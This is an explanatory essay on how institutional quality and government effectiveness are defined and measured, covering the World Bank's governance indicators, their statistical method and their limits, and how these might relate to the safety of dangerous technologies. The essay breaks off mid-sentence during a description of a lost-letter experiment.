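# Institutional quality and the safe development of powerful technology: how government effectiveness is measured and what it changes

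## What institutional quality means and how it could affect the safety of a technology

Institutional quality is how well a country's governing rules and organisations work in practice. The term comes from political science and development economics, and covers officials' competence, impartiality, accountability and freedom from corruption. Economists took up the idea mainly because it seemed to explain why some countries grow rich and others stay poor. A narrower question is whether countries with better institutions also handle dangerous technologies more safely.

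Governments have decades of experience with aircraft, reactors and epidemics, but far less with advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review on governing such systems, lists the history of earlier technologies as one source of lessons.

### The terms

Institutions are the lasting rules and organisations through which a society makes and enforces collective decisions, such as land ownership laws and health inspectorates. *What Is Quality of Government?* (Rothstein and Teorell, 2008) opens with a story that involves both. Across the street from an airport on the Caribbean island of St Lucia, women sold cheap, excellent food from two run-down sheds, while most travellers ate bad, expensive food in the terminal. The women had thought about building a proper café, but decided against it because they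 were squatters whom the authorities could evict at any time, and because they expected health inspectors to want bribes of a size they could not predict. St Lucia had an inspectorate, but the people subject to it did not expect fair treatment, which is a problem of institutional quality.

Government effectiveness is the part of institutional quality that concerns the civil service, public services, and the making and execution of policy. The World Bank publishes a score of the same name, and its *Government Effectiveness (GE)* (2025) also includes the credibility of a government's decisions. Childhood vaccination, for example, requires planning the programme, staffing the clinics and keeping both going for years. According to the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency that uses the World Bank score, countries with independent and merit-based bureaucracies do this better.

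State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, whether or not they are good. Researchers most often measure it by taxation, because every state needs taxes and few people pay them willingly. Fukuyama (2013) points out in *What Is Governance?* that the United States showed in both world wars that it could collect far more tax than it does in peacetime. The peacetime level reflects a choice about how large the government should be, so low tax revenue is weak evidence of low capacity.

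Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. For example, an aviation authority's inspectors might mostly come from the national airline and hope to return there on better pay, so they agree when the airline asks to put off a costly repair. Such failures can happen without bribery, which is why Rothstein and Teorell insist that good government means more than the absence of corruption. Singapore illustrates the difference. The Online Citizen's *Singapore ranked third least corrupt globally for second year in a row* (2026) also notes that *The Economist* ranked the country fourth in the world for crony capitalism in 2023, based on how much billionaire wealth comes from industries that benefit from state favouritism. This measure cannot show that any particular regulator in Singapore favours the firms it oversees, but it does show that a clean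 record on bribery does not rule out capture.

### Three definitions that disagree

The World Bank defines governance most broadly, as "the traditions and institutions by which authority in a country is exercised". It publishes six scores, for government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law, control of corruption, political stability, and "voice and accountability", which is roughly how much say citizens have over their rulers. Rothstein and Teorell object that this definition is about as broad as any definition of politics. It combines how people gain power, how they use it and which policies they choose. The Bank's researchers have also written of a government's capacity to carry out "sound policies", which requires someone to decide which policies are sound. If international experts decide, parties and voters have little left to argue about.

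Fukuyama, a political scientist, defines governance narrowly as how well a government makes rules, enforces them and delivers services. A dictatorship can do that well or badly, just as a democracy can. Development agencies generally believe that democracy and good administration support each other, but Fukuyama regards this as a theory that still needs testing. He leaves democracy out of his definition because including it would make that test impossible.

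He then splits the quality of a bureaucracy into capacity, meaning its resources and the professionalism of its staff, and autonomy, meaning how far politicians let officials use their own judgment. Autonomy shrinks as politicians issue more orders and make them more detailed. Too little autonomy makes an agency slow and timid, while too much lets it choose its own goals, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy before the two world wars. The right amount depends on capacity, because incompetent or corrupt officials need tight rules, while well-trained ones do better work with fewer. By the same reasoning, a safety regulator with a handful of half-trained inspectors should probably hold them to a checklist, but one full of experienced engineers does worse work if it never lets them depart from it.

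Rothstein and Teorell define institutional quality as impartiality. When officials apply a law or policy, they should consider nothing about the person or the case that the law or policy did not specify beforehand. An official may therefore give extra help to poor families if the law provides for it, but may not withhold that help from some of them because of their ethnicity. Rothstein and Teorell require democracy in how people gain power as well as impartiality in how they use it, so Hong Kong and Singapore, which had built fairly impartial bureaucracies without democracy, do not meet their standard. They treat effectiveness as secondary but expect it to follow from impartiality, partly because an impartial state hires on merit and partly because corrupt officials tend to invent slow procedures so that they can collect bribes for speeding them up.

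Fukuyama thinks a state could treat everyone alike and still be unable to deliver much, so he wants evidence that impartiality brings capacity. Teorell later surveyed public administration scholars about 52 countries for *The Impact of Quality of Government as Impartiality* and reported that impartial institutions affect trust in institutions and economic growth. This supports caring about impartiality, but it does not answer Fukuyama's objection, because a country can grow for many reasons besides competent ministries.

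Rothstein objects to defining good government only by how well a state carries out its policies, because it seems perverse to say that a state with ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards is better governed than one whose guards take bribes. Fukuyama grants that means and ends cannot be cleanly separated. But he notes that impartiality alone does not solve the problem, since a guard who kills everyone he is ordered to kill is more impartial than one who spares some for money. Rothstein and Teorell's answer is that democracy limits what a state may do in the name of impartiality, and that apartheid laws would count against a government however evenly its officials applied them.

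Both sides refuse to define good government by its results. Fukuyama argues that results depend on society as well as the state. The Coleman Report, a study of American schools in the 1960s, found that pupils' families and friends mattered much more than what the public sector put in. Rothstein and Teorell say it is circular to claim that growth requires good governance while defining good governance as whatever promotes growth. The same problem arises with safety. If we call a government good because its aircraft rarely crash, we can no longer test whether good government prevents crashes.

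China's rating depends heavily on how institutional quality is defined. In the World Bank's scores for 2010, which Fukuyama reproduces, China stood at the 60th percentile for government effectiveness and at the 5th for voice and accountability. Fukuyama found even the effectiveness score hard to interpret. He judged the national government's economic management "nothing short of miraculous" but believed that many local authorities were doing badly, and he doubted that one number could describe both. Under Rothstein and Teorell's definition, China would score lower however its officials behaved, because it lacks democratic access to power. BusinessWorld (2026) reported that China placed 39th in the Chandler Good Government Index. That index rates the capabilities of 133 governments, and none of the seven pillars listed in Bernama's *Asia Pacific Outpaces The World In Governance Gains, The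 Chandler Index Finds* (2026) is for elections. A study of whether well-governed countries run safer reactors could therefore classify China as well or poorly governed, depending on the definition it used.

National scores also miss differences between agencies. Fukuyama cites work that measured more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately, because Brazil has "islands of excellence" that an average would hide. A country's nuclear regulator could be much better or worse than its other agencies.

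### Why writers on catastrophic risk took up the question

The philosopher Toby Ord did much to interest people who study the worst possible disasters in institutions. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself, while its foresight and ability to coordinate have lagged dangerously behind. In this literature, an existential risk is a threat that could by itself end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as a large asteroid or an engineered pandemic. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, and a security factor makes it less likely.

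Ord explains how to size a factor in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview from the year the book came out. Take the total risk over the coming century, imagine a world in which the factor is absent but everything else starts out the same, and subtract:

size of a risk factor = (total risk as things stand) − (total risk without the factor)

Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. He guessed that removing any chance of war between great powers would take away a tenth of that risk, or about one in sixty, mostly because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That is far more than the risk he attributed to asteroids. The reductions from removing each factor separately need not add up to the total risk, because the factors overlap and removing one may achieve less once another is gone.

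For a security factor, the subtraction is reversed, so we subtract the lower risk in a world with more of that factor from the current risk. Institutional quality is an obvious candidate. NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar held during the COVID-19 crisis, quotes Ord's view that "either we destroy ourselves or we build institutions to manage it". But Ord also called the idea of risk and security factors dangerous, because nearly everything people already value, such as education, can pass for a security factor, and the label could draw effort away from neglected work on particular threats. Anyone who claims that good government reduces risk therefore has to say how, and by how much.

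### Five steps from institutions to safety

Institutional quality could affect a technology's safety through how well a government does five tasks: noticing a danger, deciding what to do about it, enforcing the decision, correcting mistakes, and keeping promises to other states. A government can be good at some of these and bad at others.

A government has to notice a risk before it can manage it, and when it fails to notice, things can seem calm. States had nuclear weapons from 1945, but Ord told 80,000 Hours that nobody thought of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, until 1982 and 1983. Scientists discovered it partly by studying other planets, including dust storms on Mars. For almost four decades, governments planned for nuclear war without knowing about one of its gravest effects. It is not clear that a better civil service would have helped,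 but a government can pay people to look for such risks and listen to them when they find something.

A government may also see a danger clearly and do little about it. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that many biosecurity specialists expected a burst of panic spending after COVID-19, followed by neglect, but the burst never came. Spending to protect against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Decisions can also fail because politicians give an agency conflicting jobs. Fukuyama mentions state-owned utilities that must recover their costs, serve the poor and offer business customers efficient prices. A regulator ordered both to promote an industry and to police it has much the same problem.

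When enforcement fails, the rules exist but people ignore them. If St Lucia's inspectors do sell their approval, customers can't rely on a hygiene certificate on a café wall as evidence that the kitchen is clean, because the owner paid for it. Even an agency that hires on merit and refuses every bribe can fail if it has too few inspectors or no power to close anything down. These two failures may look identical from outside, since unsafe kitchens stay open in both cases, but the government would need to discipline inspectors to stop bribery and spend more money to fix a staff shortage. The disagreement between Fukuyama and his critics matters most in practice at this step, because inspection needs both capacity and impartiality.

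Correcting mistakes means finding out why something went wrong, or nearly did, and changing the rules or the practice as a result. Skills can decay unnoticed. Ord thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before the COVID-19 pandemic, but came to believe that they fell short. He passes on the hypothesis that they could have managed such a crisis a generation earlier but lost the ability through decades of not needing it. His other example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible in order to study it. By his account, credible investigations divide about evenly on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, yet such research continued more or less as before. Even odds that a laboratory leak caused a disaster of that size would seem to be reason enough for a government to tighten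 laboratory rules without waiting for a final verdict.

The last task is keeping promises to other states, which matters because radiation, pathogens and arms races cross borders. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, nearly lapsed in 2021. President Trump had intended to let it expire, but the incoming Biden administration renewed it at the last minute. The treaty allowed no further renewal, and the extension ran out in February 2026. Both countries had the capacity to count and dismantle warheads, but it was uncertain whether a new government would keep its predecessor's commitments. Imperial Germany and Japan had a related but worse problem, because their generals ran their own foreign policy and their foreign ministries could not make credible promises on the generals' behalf. A sign of failure at this task is that other states arm themselves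 because they expect a breach.

### Building, running and responding

"Safer" can refer to three outcomes: whether a country develops a dangerous technology at all, how safely it runs the technology, and how well it responds when disaster strikes. Writers often fail to distinguish these outcomes, and institutions may improve one while worsening another.

Suppose that a capable government halves the yearly chance of an accident at each nuclear plant, but its capability also lets it build ten plants where a weaker government builds one. It should then expect five times as many accidents in total, even though each plant is twice as safe. Comparing national accident counts with government scores would therefore suggest that good institutions are dangerous, while comparing accidents per plant would suggest the opposite.

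A country with no nuclear reactors has no reactor accidents, but this doesn't show how good its institutions are. Its government may have weighed the risks and decided against reactors, or it may have been unable to build one. Similarly, tax revenue can be low because a government chooses to tax lightly or because it can't collect more. In both cases, researchers need to know what the government could have done.

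Pandemics involve all three outcomes. A government decides whether to permit gain-of-function research. Laboratories may then fail to contain their pathogens, and Ord warns that the record of escapes is much worse than people realise. When an outbreak comes, whatever its source, the country needs tests, hospitals and vaccines. Experts predicted that a COVID-19 vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but several different vaccines were ready within one. The scientific capacity that produced them is closely related to the capacity that makes risky virology possible, so a country may score well on response partly for the same reason that it has more risky research to contain.

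## How the World Bank turns opinions into a score for government effectiveness

The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are six governance scores that the World Bank publishes each year for more than 200 countries and territories. They first appeared in 1999, with data going back to 1996. The team that produces them combines ratings that other organisations and other parts of the Bank already collect, rather than running its own surveys. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the current method, which the Bank introduced in December 2025.

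The World Bank groups its six scores into pairs. "Voice and accountability" and "political stability" cover how a country chooses and replaces its government. "Government effectiveness" and "regulatory quality" cover how well the government makes and carries out policy. "Rule of law" and "control of corruption" cover how much citizens and the state respect the rules.

Government effectiveness is a better measure for studying safety than regulatory quality, although it too is very general. The Bank defines regulatory quality as the ability to make rules that promote private business, and measures it with questions about red tape, price controls, customs rules and the time managers spend dealing with regulations. An inspectorate that held up unsafe factories could well lower its country's regulatory quality score.

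All six scores use perception data, which are ratings by citizens, firms or experts rather than records or direct tests of what a government does. Jiang and colleagues give several reasons. People act on what they expect officials to do, as the food sellers in St Lucia did when they decided against a café. Bribery leaves few records, and a law may exist on paper without anyone enforcing it. Governments also find it harder to manipulate outside opinion than to pass a law that an index counts. But ideology and recent events can influence opinions. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions that the United States' score for political stability fell between 2000 and 2002 because raters thought terrorism more likely after the attacks of September 11, although the country's political process had not changed.

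### The questions behind the score

The Bank accepts a source only if it measures perceptions, collects its own data, covers several countries, appears regularly, documents its methods and comes from someone other than a single national government. The Bank excludes Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index because the index compiles other people's ratings, and the World Values Survey because about eight years pass between its rounds in a given country. Of the 35 sources that qualify, 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments by development banks, non-governmental organisations, academic institutes and companies that sell risk ratings.

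The World Bank's list of questions for government effectiveness draws on 21 of the 35. Seven of these are "representative", which means that they cover countries in every region and at every income level:

- The Economist Intelligence Unit and the PRS Group, two commercial companies, rate the quality of the bureaucracy.
- Crisis24, which advises travellers and businesses on security, rates the security services.
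- S&P Global rates the risks of infrastructure disruption and state failure.
- The Gallup World Poll asks residents whether they are satisfied with public transport, roads and schools.
- The World Economic Forum asks executives about seaports, trains, roads and primary schools.
- The Bank's own Enterprise Surveys ask firms whether transport, electricity or tax administration gets in their way.

The other 14 cover one region or one group of countries. Development banks rate budget management and public administration in poorer countries that qualify for cheap loans. The Arab Barometer asks about rubbish collection and water supply, the Asian Barometer asks how well the government can enforce laws, and the Eurobarometer asks whether people trust their government.

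For a rich country that few regional surveys cover, the score therefore depends largely on the seven global sources, which include many questions about roads, trains and schools but none about safety inspectors, reactors or laboratories. One regional source, the Africa Integrity Indicators, does include a question about a dangerous technology, namely whether a country has a working system for monitoring the safety of air transport. The Bank averages this question with 11 others into a single figure for that source, so it has very little influence on the score. Still, a researcher who used the score to explain air safety in Africa would be relying partly on opinions about air safety itself.

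Experts at commercial companies supply about 40 percent of the observations for government effectiveness, counting each country and year separately. Surveys supply a third, international organisations 17 percent and non-governmental organisations 10 percent. So companies that rate risk for paying clients have more influence on this score than on most of the others.

### From answers to a common scale

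Suppose that a source asks experts two questions about a country's civil service, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the answers are 4.0 and 3.6. The Bank first converts each answer to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best:

rescaled answer = (answer − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The answers become 3/4 = 0.75 and 2.6/4 = 0.65, and the Bank averages them to get a single score of 0.70 for this source. Averaging keeps a source from counting for more just because it has more questions.

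When a source publishes only every few years, the Bank carries the last figure forward. The Asian Barometer appears every three to five years, so a score dated 2024 may contain opinions that are several years old. Carrying figures forward hardly affects the level of the scores. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores without the carried-forward figures, and the results correlated with the published ones at more than 0.99, although the average uncertainty of the 2024 government effectiveness scores grew by 6.4 percent. Old opinions matter more to someone checking whether a reform in one year came before an improvement in safety the next.

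A 0.70 from one source may not mean the same as a 0.70 from another. One group of experts might put nearly every country between 0.6 and 1, while another uses the whole scale. The Bank therefore has to work out what score each source gives an average country, and how much that source's ratings rise as governments get better.

### The unobserved components model

Nobody can observe government effectiveness directly, so the Bank treats each source as a noisy signal of it. The statistical model is

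y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is a source's number for a country in a given year, on the scale from 0 to 1, g is the country's true government effectiveness, and ε (epsilon) is the source's error for that country. The source gives a country with g = 0 a number of α (alpha) on average, and its number rises by β (beta) when g rises by one unit. The unit is the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. About two thirds of countries lie within one unit of the world average, and nearly all lie within 2.5.

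The error has two parts. The first arises when experts misjudge a country or a survey happens to reach unusually contented people. The second arises when a question captures only part of the concept, as a question about satisfaction with the trains does. The Bank assumes that each source's errors average zero, follow a bell curve with variance σ² (sigma squared), and are independent of other sources' errors. A larger σ² means a less reliable source.

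Rearranging the equation turns y into a reading of g:

reading = (y − α) / β = g + ε

If the expert source above has an α of 0.50 and a β of 0.20, its score of 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.20 = 1.0. These experts therefore place the country one standard deviation above the world average.

The Bank then combines the readings, giving more weight to more precise sources. Precision is 1/σ², also written σ⁻², and the weight of source k is

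w(k) = σ⁻²(k) / (1 + Σσ⁻²)

where Σσ⁻² adds up the precision of every source available for that country. When the world average is zero, the estimate of g is the sum of the readings, each multiplied by its weight. When the average is some other number, μ (mu), the Bank subtracts μ from each reading before weighting it and adds μ back at the end. The uncertainty of the estimate is

standard deviation = (1 + Σσ⁻²)^(−1/2)

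Every extra source makes the sum larger and the standard deviation smaller. The published margin of error runs from 1.64 standard deviations below the estimate to 1.64 above it. If the assumptions hold, the country's true level has a 90 percent chance of lying in that range.

The 1 in both formulas is the variance around the world average that the Bank assumes for countries before looking at any source. This assumption pulls every estimate towards the average, most strongly when sources are few or poor. A country with a reading of 1.0 from a single source whose error variance is 1 gets an estimate of only 0.5. A badly governed country that few organisations rate will therefore tend to look better than it is.

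Since nobody knows the true g, the Bank has to infer each σ² from how well the sources agree. For the representative sources, it finds the one common pattern that best explains how their ratings vary together across countries. If λ (lambda) is a source's correlation with that pattern, the Bank's formulas reduce to

σ² = 1/λ² − 1

A source with a correlation of 0.9 has an error variance of 0.23, and one with a correlation of 0.7 has an error variance of 1.04, so the first gets more than four times as much weight. For regional sources, the Bank compares ratings with the estimates from representative sources, because the average country in a region may be well above or below the world average.

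Agreement among sources shows accuracy only if their errors are independent. Experts who read the same newspapers could all make the same mistake, and the true uncertainty would then be larger than the published range. The Bank excludes expert assessments that openly draw on existing ratings, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that experts' judgments may still overlap.

### A worked example

Suppose three sources rate country A in a year when the world average is 0. One is the experts from the earlier example, and the other two are surveys of firms and households.

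| Source | Error variance σ² | Precision σ⁻² | Weight | Reading | Weight × reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.25 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Firms | 0.5 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Households | 1 | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

The precisions add up to 7, so the denominator of each weight is 8. The last column adds up to 0.675, which is A's estimate. The weights add up to 0.875, and the remaining 0.125 goes to the world average of 0. The estimate is higher than the plain average of the three readings, 0.6, because the most precise source is also the most favourable.

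The standard deviation is 8^(−1/2), or 0.354. Multiplying it by 1.64 gives a margin of ±0.58, so A's true level probably lies between 0.10 and 1.25.

Country B, which the same sources rate, has an estimate of 0.35 and a range from −0.23 to 0.93, which overlaps A's range between 0.10 and 0.93. The Bank's rule of thumb is that when ranges overlap, the difference is not statistically significant. A still has about a 74 percent chance of being better governed than B, because the difference of 0.325 has a standard deviation of 0.5 (the square root of 1/8 + 1/8). A league table that puts A above B therefore has about a one in four chance of being wrong.

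The overlap rule is stricter than necessary for a single comparison. Two countries with these margins must be 1.16 apart before their ranges separate, but a direct test of the difference at the same 90 percent level requires only 0.82. Readers can use the direct test to compare two particular countries, but the Bank's rule is safer for scanning a long table, because among thousands of comparisons many will look significant by chance.

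Finally, the Bank converts the estimate to a score from 0 to 100, using a worst and a best benchmark:

score = 100 × (g − worst) / (best − worst)

If the benchmarks are −2.5 and 2.5, A scores 63.5 (range 51.9 to 75.1) and B scores 57.0 (range 45.4 to 68.6). The ranges overlap as much as before because only the units have changed.

The actual benchmarks differ from one dimension to another. The Bank calculates them from two imaginary countries, one that gets a 1 from every representative source and one that gets a 0 from every representative source. A score of 50 is halfway between the two and is not necessarily the world average, which for government effectiveness is in the low to mid 50s.

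### What the Bank changed in December 2025

*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) describes the method the Bank used until then, which estimated the source parameters α, β and σ² afresh every year and set each year's world average at zero. If every government had improved by the same amount, no score would have moved, and a government that stood still while the others improved would have seemed to get worse. The Bank now estimates one set of source parameters for the whole period from 1996 to 2024, and expects to keep it until the next major update. The world average can change from year to year, as long as it averages zero over the whole period. A change in a country's score can therefore reflect a change in its own level, not just in its position relative to others.

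The scale from 0 to 100 is also new. Earlier editions gave percentile ranks. China's 60th percentile for 2010, which Fukuyama reproduced, meant that about 60 percent of economies ranked below it. On the new scale, a score of 60 means that a country is 60 percent of the way from the worst benchmark to the best. An advisory committee of 16 experts helped with the revision, but the new scale came from the Bank's team.

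The Bank added three household surveys, the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer, and uses all three in the government effectiveness score. It dropped the US State Department's report on human trafficking and a French aid agency's database of institutions because a single government produces each one. It also dropped the ratings from Political and Economic Risk Consultancy, which had designed them to study individual countries rather than to compare countries.

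The team also removed 27 political questions, on matters such as freedom of association, satisfaction with democracy and war between states. It judged that they had weakly established links to economic results, were too vague, or concerned events largely outside one government's control. None of the 27 belonged to government effectiveness.

A question may now count towards two dimensions. For example, development banks' ratings of how efficiently a state collects revenue count towards both government effectiveness and regulatory quality. A researcher who uses both scores in one analysis should expect them to be correlated partly because they share questions.

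The World Bank also changed its definition of government effectiveness. An earlier version included the civil service's independence from political pressures, which is close to what Fukuyama means by autonomy, but the new one leaves this out. Among the current questions, only those from the Africa Integrity Indicators explicitly cover political interference in civil servants' work, so the score is weak evidence of whether a regulator can resist a minister.

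The Bank recalculated every score back to 1996, so figures from older downloads are not comparable with new ones. For government effectiveness, most of the differences between the old and new estimates for 2023 came from the changes to sources and questions, and less from the new model.

The newest scores in late August 2026 were for 2024, according to the World Bank's online data page *Voice and Accountability* (2025). Scores for 2025 may follow soon, since the Bank usually publishes in October, though it released the last edition in mid-December.

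### What the scores can tell apart

For 2024, more than 60 percent of all pairs of economies have ranges that do not overlap. The share runs from 55 percent for political stability to 69 percent for voice and accountability and for the rule of law. Two hundred economies make 19,900 pairs, so several thousand comparisons remain undecided. Most of these are between countries with similar scores, which are often the comparisons people care about.

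Change within a country is much harder to detect. Averaged over the six dimensions, about 7 percent of economies improved significantly between 2004 and 2024 and about 6 percent declined significantly, again meaning that the ranges for the two years do not overlap. For government effectiveness, the estimate rose in 65.3 percent of economies and fell in the rest, but only around 7 percent rose by more than the margins of error allow for, and roughly 0.5 percent, or about one economy, fell by that much. In more than nine economies in ten, the score changed too little to show whether the government became more or less effective over the twenty years. Researchers studying whether better government makes reactors safer can therefore compare one country with another, but they will usually learn little from comparing a country's score with its own past scores.

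The world average for government effectiveness rose until about 2016 and seems to have slipped slightly after 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jiang and colleagues call the rise statistically significant. They calculated the range around the average by recomputing it 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random tenth of economies. This range shows how much the average depends on which economies are included, but it doesn't include the measurement error in each country's score, so the evidence for a worldwide improvement is weaker than their claim suggests.

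They also tested how much the scores depend on their choice of sources and weights. Leaving out each source in turn gave scores that correlated with the published ones at 0.96 or more, and weighting every source equally gave correlations of at least 0.97. This is reassuring about the broad picture, but less so about the order of countries with similar scores. If two versions of a score, each with a standard deviation of 1, correlate at 0.97, a country's two values still typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Where many countries have similar scores, a difference of that size can move one of them many places in the ranking.

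Outsiders can check much of this work. *Reproducibility Package for The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Romano, Loayza and colleagues, 2026) contains the code and most of the data, but users have to buy the commercial companies' ratings. The Bank publishes each company's average for each dimension, so anyone can see how a company's overall view of a country entered the score, but not how it answered each question.

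### Reading a country's score

The Bank's website gives every country's estimate and score with a 90 percent range, and anyone can download the whole dataset. Other sites often copy only the estimate. Trading Economics' *United States*, for example, lists 1.2172 for American government effectiveness in 2023, a figure from before the revision. The estimate is far too imprecise to justify four decimal places.

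When a range is missing, a reader can estimate it roughly. According to the World Bank, a typical country's score uses about nine sources, and the margin for a score from one source is about twice as wide as that of a score from five. If all sources were equally precise, this ratio would imply a precision of about 3 for each, since (1 + 5 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 4 and the square root of 4 is 2. Nine such sources give a standard deviation of 1/√28, or 0.19, and a margin of about ±0.31.

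The table below applies that margin to three estimates for 2022. The estimates come from *United States*, a web page that also reproduces figures from before the revision, so they are useful for practice but not as current scores.

| Country | Rank in 2022 | Estimate | Rough 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1st | 2.14 | 1.83 to 2.45 |
| Japan | 9th | 1.62 | 1.31 to 1.93 |
| United States | 27th | 1.26 | 0.95 to 1.57 |

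Singapore and the United States clearly differ. Japan's range overlaps with both of theirs, so under the Bank's rule it can't be distinguished from either Singapore, in first place, or the United States, in 27th. A direct test would separate Japan from Singapore, because their scores are 0.52 apart and the margin of error for the difference is about 0.44, but it would not separate Japan from the United States. The seven economies from Japan in 9th place to Ireland in 15th are within 0.07 of one another, so their order means almost nothing.

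According to the same page, Japan's estimate rose by 19 percent in a year. Percentage changes make no sense on this scale, because zero is the world average, not an absence of government. A country that went from 0.01 to 0.02 would double its estimate while hardly changing. Japan's estimate rose by about 0.26, and with the rough margins above, its ranges for the two years overlap. The Bank warns that most yearly changes are too small to interpret. Some occur only because a source was added to or removed from the calculation.

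A current assessment of these countries, or of China or Britain, should take the score and its range from the Bank's own dataset, state the edition and year, and check how many sources rate the country. Two countries with the same score can have very different ranges if nine organisations rate one and two rate the other.

Some users need a cut-off regardless of the margins of error. MCC subtracts the median score of a country's income group from the country's own score, so zero is the group's median. Countries at 0.05 and −0.05 then fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, although the data cannot distinguish them. An aid agency with a limited budget may have to accept this, but someone assessing safety can report the uncertainty instead.

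The scores are often "too coarse to guide the design of specific governance reforms", according to the World Bank's *What are the WGI?*, and they are not meant to show whether a particular reform worked. The Bank recommends detailed country studies for both purposes. It does not combine the six scores into one because the result would be too broad to interpret, and its margin of error would be hard to calculate when many sources feed several dimensions. The Bank also considers perceptions insufficient on their own and recommends reading them alongside administrative records and audit findings. The score can describe the government around a nuclear or aviation regulator, but judging the regulator itself requires other evidence.

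## Choosing among measures and checking that they measure the right thing

Researchers who want an alternative to the World Bank's score can ask experts narrower questions, combine published figures into an index, read a government's own records, or test it with a small task, such as returning ten undeliverable letters. The methods differ mainly in how much judgment they require. An expert rating a civil service has to decide what counts as good, while counting the returned letters takes little judgment.

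### Asking experts about particular practices

The International Country Risk Guide, a commercial product of the PRS Group, rates the strength of a country's bureaucracy, including how it recruits and trains staff. The ratings cover about 140 countries and go back to 1984, twelve years before the World Bank's scores begin. Hanson and Sigman (2021) use the ratings in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* but repeat a warning that analysts may be judging how the economy or society is doing instead of the bureaucracy. The ratings also can't serve as an independent check on the World Bank's government effectiveness score, because the PRS Group is one of its seven global sources.

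V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project, asks experts how far public officials respect the law in their work. This question comes close to measuring impartiality as Rothstein and Teorell define it. A researcher who suspects that unfair inspection makes a technology dangerous would do better with this item than with the government effectiveness score, which includes many questions about roads and schools.

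The Quality of Government expert survey, also from Gothenburg, covers hiring and careers in more than 100 countries. *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (Chong, La Porta and colleagues, 2014) describes its questions. Experts answer on a scale from 1 (hardly ever) to 7 (almost always) whether merit decides who gets a government job, whether political connections do, whether recruits sit a formal examination, and whether they stay for the rest of their careers. Other questions concern pay and what officials try to achieve, such as helping citizens or following rules. A government can tell what to change from a low score on merit hiring, but rarely from a low score for effectiveness.

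The survey builds on work by Peter Evans and James Rauch, who in 1999 published ratings of recruitment, career ladders and pay in 35 countries. Their data also came from experts rather than personnel files, but a question such as whether recruits sit an examination is fairly factual. Their index and the Gothenburg one correlate at 0.67 across those 35 countries. If the two differed only because of random errors of equal size, about a third of the variation in each would be noise, and a simple regression would understate the effect of professional hiring by about a third. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real change, because Evans and Rauch's ratings cover 1970 to 1990.

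### Composite indices

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration* compares 120 countries using 82 figures from 17 data sources. The 2024 edition, still current in August 2026, ranked Singapore first, Norway second, and Canada and Denmark joint third.

The index rescales its source data so that the lowest-scoring country gets 0 and the highest-scoring one gets 1. A country's score can therefore change because another country's data changed. Suppose the worst country has a raw figure of 20, the best has 80, and a third has 50. The third country scores 0.5. If the best country then improves to 100, the third country's score falls to 0.375, even though its raw figure is still 50.

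The overall rank can also hide large differences. Estonia, France, Spain and the United States tied for ninth, but the United States came 5th for strategy and leadership and 22nd for national delivery, while Spain came 4th for public policy and 28th for people and processes. The part of the index that concerns staff is more useful than the overall rank for judging whether a government could staff a new inspectorate. The Blavatnik School of Government also warns that a high rank for national delivery does not necessarily mean better policy outcomes. It deliberately left out services such as health and education, where delivery is closely tied to policy goals.

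A composite can improve even when most of its parts do not. Only two of the Chandler Good Government Index's seven pillars improved in the year it recorded a five-year high in global governance performance, according to the press release *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (AAP, 2026).

### Tax records and estimates of state capacity

A tax authority's accounts record what a government did, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Total revenue is a poor guide to capacity because governments choose how much to tax, but the mix of taxes is a better one. To collect income tax, a state has to know what millions of people earn and check what they report. Customs duties are much easier to collect, since most goods enter through a few ports and border posts. If two countries both collect 15 percent of national income in tax, the one that relies on income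 tax probably has the better administration. But the mix is also partly a political choice, because a capable government may prefer to tax consumption.

Hanson and Sigman combine these shares with other evidence to estimate state capacity for each year from 1960 to 2015. They use 21 indicators, including tax revenue, soldiers and police officers per thousand people, how often the state holds a census, and the V-Dem and PRS ratings. Like the World Bank, they treat each indicator as a noisy signal of something that can't be observed directly. The median country has data for 12 of the 21 indicators in a given year.

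Hanson and Sigman distinguish three sides of state capacity: raising revenue, using force and administering policy. When they tried to estimate two or three separate quantities, the calculations did not produce a stable answer, so they published a single measure. They take this as a sign that the three sides support one another and are hard to separate in practice. The available indicators may also contain too little information to tell them apart.

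Their estimate is useful for history because it reaches back to the decades when many countries decided whether to build reactors. It is less useful for judging a regulator today because the series ends in 2015 and a state scores higher for having soldiers and police, who contribute little to inspecting a reactor.

### Posting letters to streets that do not exist

Chong and colleagues wanted a measure whose inputs they knew exactly. Between December 2010 and February 2011 they mailed ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of the country's five largest cities. Every envelope was addressed to a common local name at an invented company, on a false street named after a composer or a Nobel laureate in economics, in a real city with its postcode where one existed. It had a return address at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and a request to send the letter back if the post office could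 not deliver it.

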